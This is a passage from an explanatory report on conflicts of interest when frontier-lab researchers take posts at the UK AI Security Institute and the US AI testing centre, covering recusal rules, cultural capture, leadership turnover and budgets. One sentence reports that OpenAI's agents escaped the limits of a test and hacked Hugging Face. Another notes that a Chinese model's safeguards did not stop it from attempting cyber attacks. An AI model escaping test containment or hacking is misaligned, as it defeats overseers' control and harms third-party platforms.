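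Clifford agreed to remain until 6 November while the government looked for a successor, on stricter terms than those of August. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic during that time. Clifford had to stand aside from decisions on the wider AI sector that might disproportionately benefit Anthropic, even indirectly, and he could not use his position as chair to help its fundraising or public profile. ARIA had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was applying the safeguards. McDonald expressed confidence in these terms but asked officials to look at ways to strengthen the department's handling of conflicts.

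Oddly, the government required closer supervision for the chair's last two months than it had in August, when his term was open-ended. Either the August terms were too weak or the government tightened them mainly to satisfy critics. The first explanation seems at least partly right, because Anthropic sells a general technology that many of ARIA's funding decisions could affect. A chair who recused himself from all of those decisions would have had trouble doing the job.

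*Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI* (2026), a hostile openDemocracy opinion piece, argued that an Anthropic executive should not see confidential information about British companies that his employer might want to buy. Recusal does not solve this problem for information he has already read. Recusal works better for people who join the government from a lab, since the secrets they bring belong to their old employer and their public duty is to the government. But if Leung or Irving had stood aside from every decision affecting their former companies, AISI would have lost their help with some of the models it most needed to test.

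The terms of Clifford's earlier appointment as the prime minister's adviser did not prevent any of this. They restricted him for ten weeks after he left that post, mainly in his investment business, Entrepreneur First, and he joined Anthropic more than a year after leaving. The business appointment rules do not list direct ministerial appointees among the people they cover. It is unclear whether he was still on AISI's advisory board in September 2026.

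### Leung's two jobs

From August 2025 Leung oversaw AISI's testing while advising the prime minister on how Britain could benefit from AI. The objection is that an adviser who wants AI companies to invest in Britain has a reason to avoid embarrassing them. A critical finding might complicate a deal, and a company negotiating with the government might expect the adviser to be helpful on both the deal and the testing. The two public duties could conflict even if she had no private interest.

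This is why the ordinary safeguards don't address the problem. Declarations and divestment deal with private gain, and recusal would have meant giving up half of one job or the other. The government had also already accepted a similar combination in January 2025, when DSIT described Clifford as AISI's vice-chair and wrote that it did not anticipate a conflict between that position and his new job advising on AI opportunities.

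The arrangement can reasonably be defended. Someone had to bring AISI's findings to the prime minister, and Leung, as head of its technical work, understood them better than an adviser who knew only the economic case. AISI would have answered to ministers who wanted growth even if she had not worked in Downing Street. It had no power to block a model, so she could not have traded away an approval.

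Leung might have affected the choice of tests, or the timing and wording of results. There is no publicly known case of AISI delaying or softening a finding after she took the second job, and it went on reporting serious weaknesses in leading models during her year in both posts. That suggests the conflict did limited harm, if any, though outsiders cannot see what AISI left out. The objection still seems right about combining the two jobs, because a separate adviser could have argued for growth while AISI's technical leader argued from the test results, and the prime minister could have heard them disagree.

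### Shared assumptions

Regulatory capture happens when a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. It can happen without shares or job offers if officials and companies have the same assumptions, friends and ideas of who deserves respect. This is called cultural capture, and it is hard to distinguish from honest agreement. The best evidence of it would be that former lab employees consistently judge the same results more favourably than equally expert colleagues from elsewhere. Nobody appears to have tested this at AISI.

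*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how industry might capture AI policy in the United States. Experts raised companies' ability to set the agenda in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, and cultural capture through status in seven. These counts reflect the experts' concerns rather than how often capture happened, and the interviews were not about AISI. The paper's recommendations included building more technical expertise in government, which was AISI's reason for hiring people like Irving.

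Irving has given the most direct evidence about himself. In *Reflections on AISI*, he recalled leaving DeepMind with the view that most of the safety research he would have wanted to do belonged inside AI companies. He now calls this "a bad take", formed with his "AI lab blinders on". He explained that some work does go more smoothly in a lab, and that people there easily come to think it is the work that matters. He added that cultural preferences and "a dose of groupthink" keep the companies' safety efforts within a narrow range.

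So a senior recruit did, by his own account, bring a lab's assumptions into government. But the bias he described was about where good research happens, which differs from a bias towards passing a company's models. At AISI he met with civil servants, lawyers and policy experts as well as machine-learning researchers, and he left with a wider view of where good research could happen. He did not say outright that government work had changed his mind, but his account fits that reading.

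Such an admission is limited because people can report only the blind spots they have noticed. Having colleagues with different blind spots is a better safeguard. AISI's leaders included academics and career civil servants from early on, which helped, but its habit of counting years of experience in frontier AI worked against variety.

The group of people around it was also small. Clifford declared shares in Phasecraft, which Hogarth chairs. He also declared that a relative had worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Leung co-founded, and had been on loan to DSIT. These links are ordinary in a young field and he disclosed them properly, but they make it more likely that the people advising on AI had heard the same arguments from the same friends.

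### Testing by consent

AISI would depend on companies' goodwill even if it had never hired anyone from a lab. A tester that expects to need access to a company's next model has a reason to be tactful about its current one. It would be evidence of such influence if AISI withheld a finding at a company's request, or if a company cut off access after a bad result, but no public case of either is known. The dispute over Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 seems to have had more to do with the US government. In December 2026, a Foreign Office minister still described AISI's relationships with developers, "including Anthropic", as strong in a written parliamentary answer (Reed and Elmore, 2026, *USA*).

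Former lab employees could ease or worsen this pressure. They may know whom to call when a company hesitates, and they can tell a technical obstacle from an excuse. They may also find it harder to criticise former colleagues whose cooperation they need. There is no public evidence of which effect was stronger for Irving and Leung. Selling shares or waiting before taking a job does not affect this pressure, and only a legal right to test would remove the companies' veto.

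In her letter of 4 September, Onwurah also asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering legal requirements. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

Parliament has had the same difficulty. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full version of a report by METR, an independent evaluation group, on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic refused, saying the redacted material could help other developers if it became public. On 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), he asked again for a copy in confidence and gave the company a week to provide it.

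## US appointments from frontier labs, 2024 to 2026

The United States founded its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month as Britain, and also sought people from the labs who could test models. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In April 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Paul Christiano the institute's head of AI safety.

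Christiano had led OpenAI's work on language model alignment until 2021. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He also founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and started a project on outside testing of frontier models that is now part of METR. His new job was to design and run tests of such models, mainly for abilities that matter to national security, and to advise on reducing the risks, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The job was similar to Irving's in Britain, and like Irving, he worked under a director who had not come from a lab. His director was Elizabeth Kelly, a former White House economic adviser.

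### The objections to Christiano

A month before the announcement, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign if Christiano got the post. It relied on at least two anonymous sources "with direct knowledge of the situation", who may not have worked at NIST. One alleged that managers had rushed the hiring and kept it quiet.

Staff reportedly objected to Christiano's beliefs, and his years at OpenAI do not seem to have come up. He had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. Staff feared these ties would compromise the institute's objectivity. Critics of the movement also thought its concern with future catastrophe drew attention away from bias, misinformation and ordinary security flaws.

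Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, replied that President Biden's executive order on AI required NIST to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, work for which Christiano was "extremely qualified". But he understood why measurement scientists were uneasy about testing for hypothetical risks, and he hoped Raimondo would reconsider if NIST was going to lose its best people over the appointment.

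Kaushik's reply is convincing on competence but weaker on objectivity, because an expert can still choose tests that suit his own view of the danger. However, the executive order had already decided some of the topics the tests would cover. Raimondo went ahead with the appointment, and no resignations over it are publicly known.

Christiano stayed on under President Trump. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in mid-2025, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* still described him as head of AI safety in July 2026. When he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation that September, the foundation called him a senior technical adviser at CAISI. It is unclear when his title changed or whether anyone took over the old one.

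He kept the government job when the foundation, a nonprofit that controls OpenAI, put him on its safety and security committee and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described him as joining both boards. In a footnote, the foundation promised that he would recuse himself at CAISI from all OpenAI matters "as well as all model evaluations", which were the main thing Raimondo had hired him to do.

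Financial News (2026) noted in *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* that Christiano's appointment to OpenAI's board added to criticism that AI companies recruit senior officials to influence regulation. His public statements give little sign that the industry has captured him. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Two months later, speaking as a private citizen, he argued that labs should stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

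But his frankness does not remove the conflict. OpenAI's competitors let CAISI test their models, and one of CAISI's advisers now helps oversee OpenAI. His recusal resolves this only if his colleagues also keep the competitors' results from him.

### What the law requires of an official with lab shares

The main US rule on conflicts of interest is a criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208. It bars federal officials from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter, such as a contract or an investigation, if the outcome would directly and predictably affect their own finances. The statute also counts the financial interests of an official's spouse, minor children and business partners, and of any organisation that the official serves as a director or employee or is negotiating with about a job. The penalty is up to a year in prison, or up to five years for a wilful breach. In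 Britain, breaking the agreed safeguards is not generally a crime.

An official with lab shares can comply by recusing themselves from the matters concerned, selling the shares, or getting a written waiver. To grant a waiver, the appointing official must first find that the interest is too small to affect the person's work. The regulations also exempt holdings of up to $15,000 in a listed company for many matters, which may cover a little Alphabet stock but not shares in a private start-up.

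Recusal would leave the head of a testing body little to do, so selling is usually the realistic choice. An official who obtains a certificate before selling can postpone capital gains tax by reinvesting in government bonds or diversified funds, which could be worth a great deal to an early lab employee.

The statute applies to Christiano's board seat even if he owns no OpenAI shares, because it treats the foundation's interests as his and the foundation holds a large stake in the company. A damaging report on a competitor's model might benefit OpenAI, which may be why his recusal covers every evaluation. The law probably also applied while he was negotiating for the seat, but the foundation wrote only that he "will" recuse himself, and what he did during the talks is unclear.

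Under a separate ethics regulation, officials who left a company within the past year normally need permission to work on a matter to which that company is a party, if a reasonable person would question their impartiality. This was not a problem for Christiano, who had left OpenAI three years before he joined the institute, but it would have been for Collin Burns.

### Four days for Collin Burns

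Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and then, from December 2024, at Anthropic. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose him to direct CAISI, a more senior position than Christiano, Irving or Leung had held at either institute.

The timing was bad because Anthropic and the Pentagon were fighting in court. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security".

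Transformer reported that the White House intervened to remove Burns four days into his tenure. But Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* for the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reported that the department selected Chris Fall instead while Burns was still being hired. The accounts may differ only on what counts as starting the job.

According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, The Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The Commerce Department gave no reason. One of its officials thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and told Mitchell the department had decided to move in a different direction.

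The Post's explanation fits the dispute with Anthropic, but it is odd that the White House had to discover something on Burns's LinkedIn profile. Perhaps the department had not properly consulted the White House. Transformer attributed the removal only "in part" to hostility towards Anthropic, so there may have been other reasons.

Burns had reportedly given up Anthropic shares to take the job, though the department did not mention this in its statement. If he had, he had already dealt with the interest that section 208 mainly covers. There was still a real question about his impartiality, because he had only just left a company whose models he would be testing. Recusing himself from Anthropic matters for a year would have resolved it, but would also have kept CAISI's director out of the work on Mythos. The department could have defended his removal on those grounds, but did not.

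The episode probably made recruitment harder. Lab researchers who give up shares and a high salary for public service can accept strict rules if they know them in advance, but it is much harder to plan for losing the job in the first week because of a previous employer that was already public knowledge.

### A centre without a permanent director

Fall came from government science. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a research nonprofit. He resigned in July 2026 after three months. Collins (2026) noted in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* that nobody had given a reason. A Commerce official told Axios for its report *Scoop* that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. In April, however, the department had presented him simply as CAISI's next director.

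Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director of CAISI. He had just become director of NIST, as NIST (2026) announced that month. The department expected to name a permanent head within weeks but had not done so by early November.

In June the administration had also told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while officials carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order assigned the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities. Some officials complained that this duplicated CAISI's existing work.

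The pause drew objections from both parties, although publishing a detailed account of how a model helps with hacking could itself help hackers. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible, partly because its reports had warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Ro Khanna, a Democrat, complained in a letter that CAISI had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). The administration's own AI plan had told CAISI to study both.

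Despite the pause, CAISI and AISI released a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyber attacks.

In October the White House was planning to bring over three of the centre's senior officials, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. Under the plan, they would report to the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Cairncross was one of the officials who had ordered the pause in publication. In about April, the month Burns was removed, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre.

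In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), used the centre's latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and money.

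Both could happen. CAISI had tested Anthropic's restricted models in June but had little say in the government's decision to block foreign access to them, so it would benefit from more influence. A permanent director with some independence would be better placed to resist pressure to change a finding than an acting one who also has to run NIST.

### Moves in the other direction, and both jobs at once

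Elizabeth Kelly left the US AI Safety Institute in February 2025, after a year as its first director. Insurance Journal credited her with agreements that let the institute test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. Later that year she joined Anthropic to lead its work on beneficial uses of AI.

US law allows such a move. A former official may never represent a new employer before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, that they worked on personally and substantially. Senior officials also may not lobby their old agency for a year after leaving. Neither rule stops them from taking the job or advising the company behind the scenes. There is no public evidence that Kelly favoured Anthropic while in office, and OpenAI had signed the same kind of agreement.

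In June 2025, the Army commissioned four technology executives into the Reserve as part-time lieutenant colonels to advise it on new technology. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and the chief technology officers of Meta and Palantir were among them and kept their company jobs. Section 208 applies to officers too, so they have to stay out of matters that would affect their employers.

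An adviser who serves for a few weeks a year can do that more easily than the director of a testing body. Even so, the government commissioned a serving OpenAI executive and ten months later dropped Burns over a job he had left, and it is hard to see a consistent principle behind both decisions.

### The two countries compared

| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Seniority | Leung: chief technology officer. Irving: research director, then chief scientist | Christiano: head of AI safety. Burns: director |
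| Separation from the lab | Leung: came straight from OpenAI. Irving: left DeepMind about four months before starting | Christiano: left OpenAI about three years before. Burns: came from Anthropic |
| Length of service | Leung: nearly three years. Irving: about two | Christiano: more than two years. Burns: four days |
| Political protection | No statute, but both stayed through a change of government | No statute; the White House removed a director within days |
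| Yearly budget | About $80 million | $10 million |

Irving and Christiano are the closest match, since they did similar work below director level and served for similar periods. Christiano stayed through a change of president. The American instability was mainly at director level, where Britain never appointed a lab researcher. AISI also changed directors, but it had a permanent one again by August 2026.

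The budget figures come from the Associated Press, which put CAISI's funding at about one-eighth of AISI's. Transformer counted about $15 million for CAISI in 2026, including part of a government loan. It put AISI's budget at almost six times that amount and its staff at more than three times CAISI's. The two estimates imply similar budgets for AISI, between $80 million and $90 million.

Money probably explains part of the difference in output. Transformer found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. The companies wrote these documents, though, and may have left out findings from CAISI.

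Political protection is harder to measure. Ministers could reorganise AISI at will, and did, but it kept its technical leaders under three prime ministers. Fortune (2025) warned in February 2025 that planned cuts to probationary federal staff, typically those in their first year, could be fatal to the US AI Safety Institute because most of its staff were that new. The US institute survived, but any young agency that recruits quickly from industry has the same weakness.

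The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee took up in June 2026, would write CAISI's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. A broader draft bill would authorise $100 million. The smaller bill would make it harder for an administration to abolish the centre, but companies could still refuse to have their models tested.
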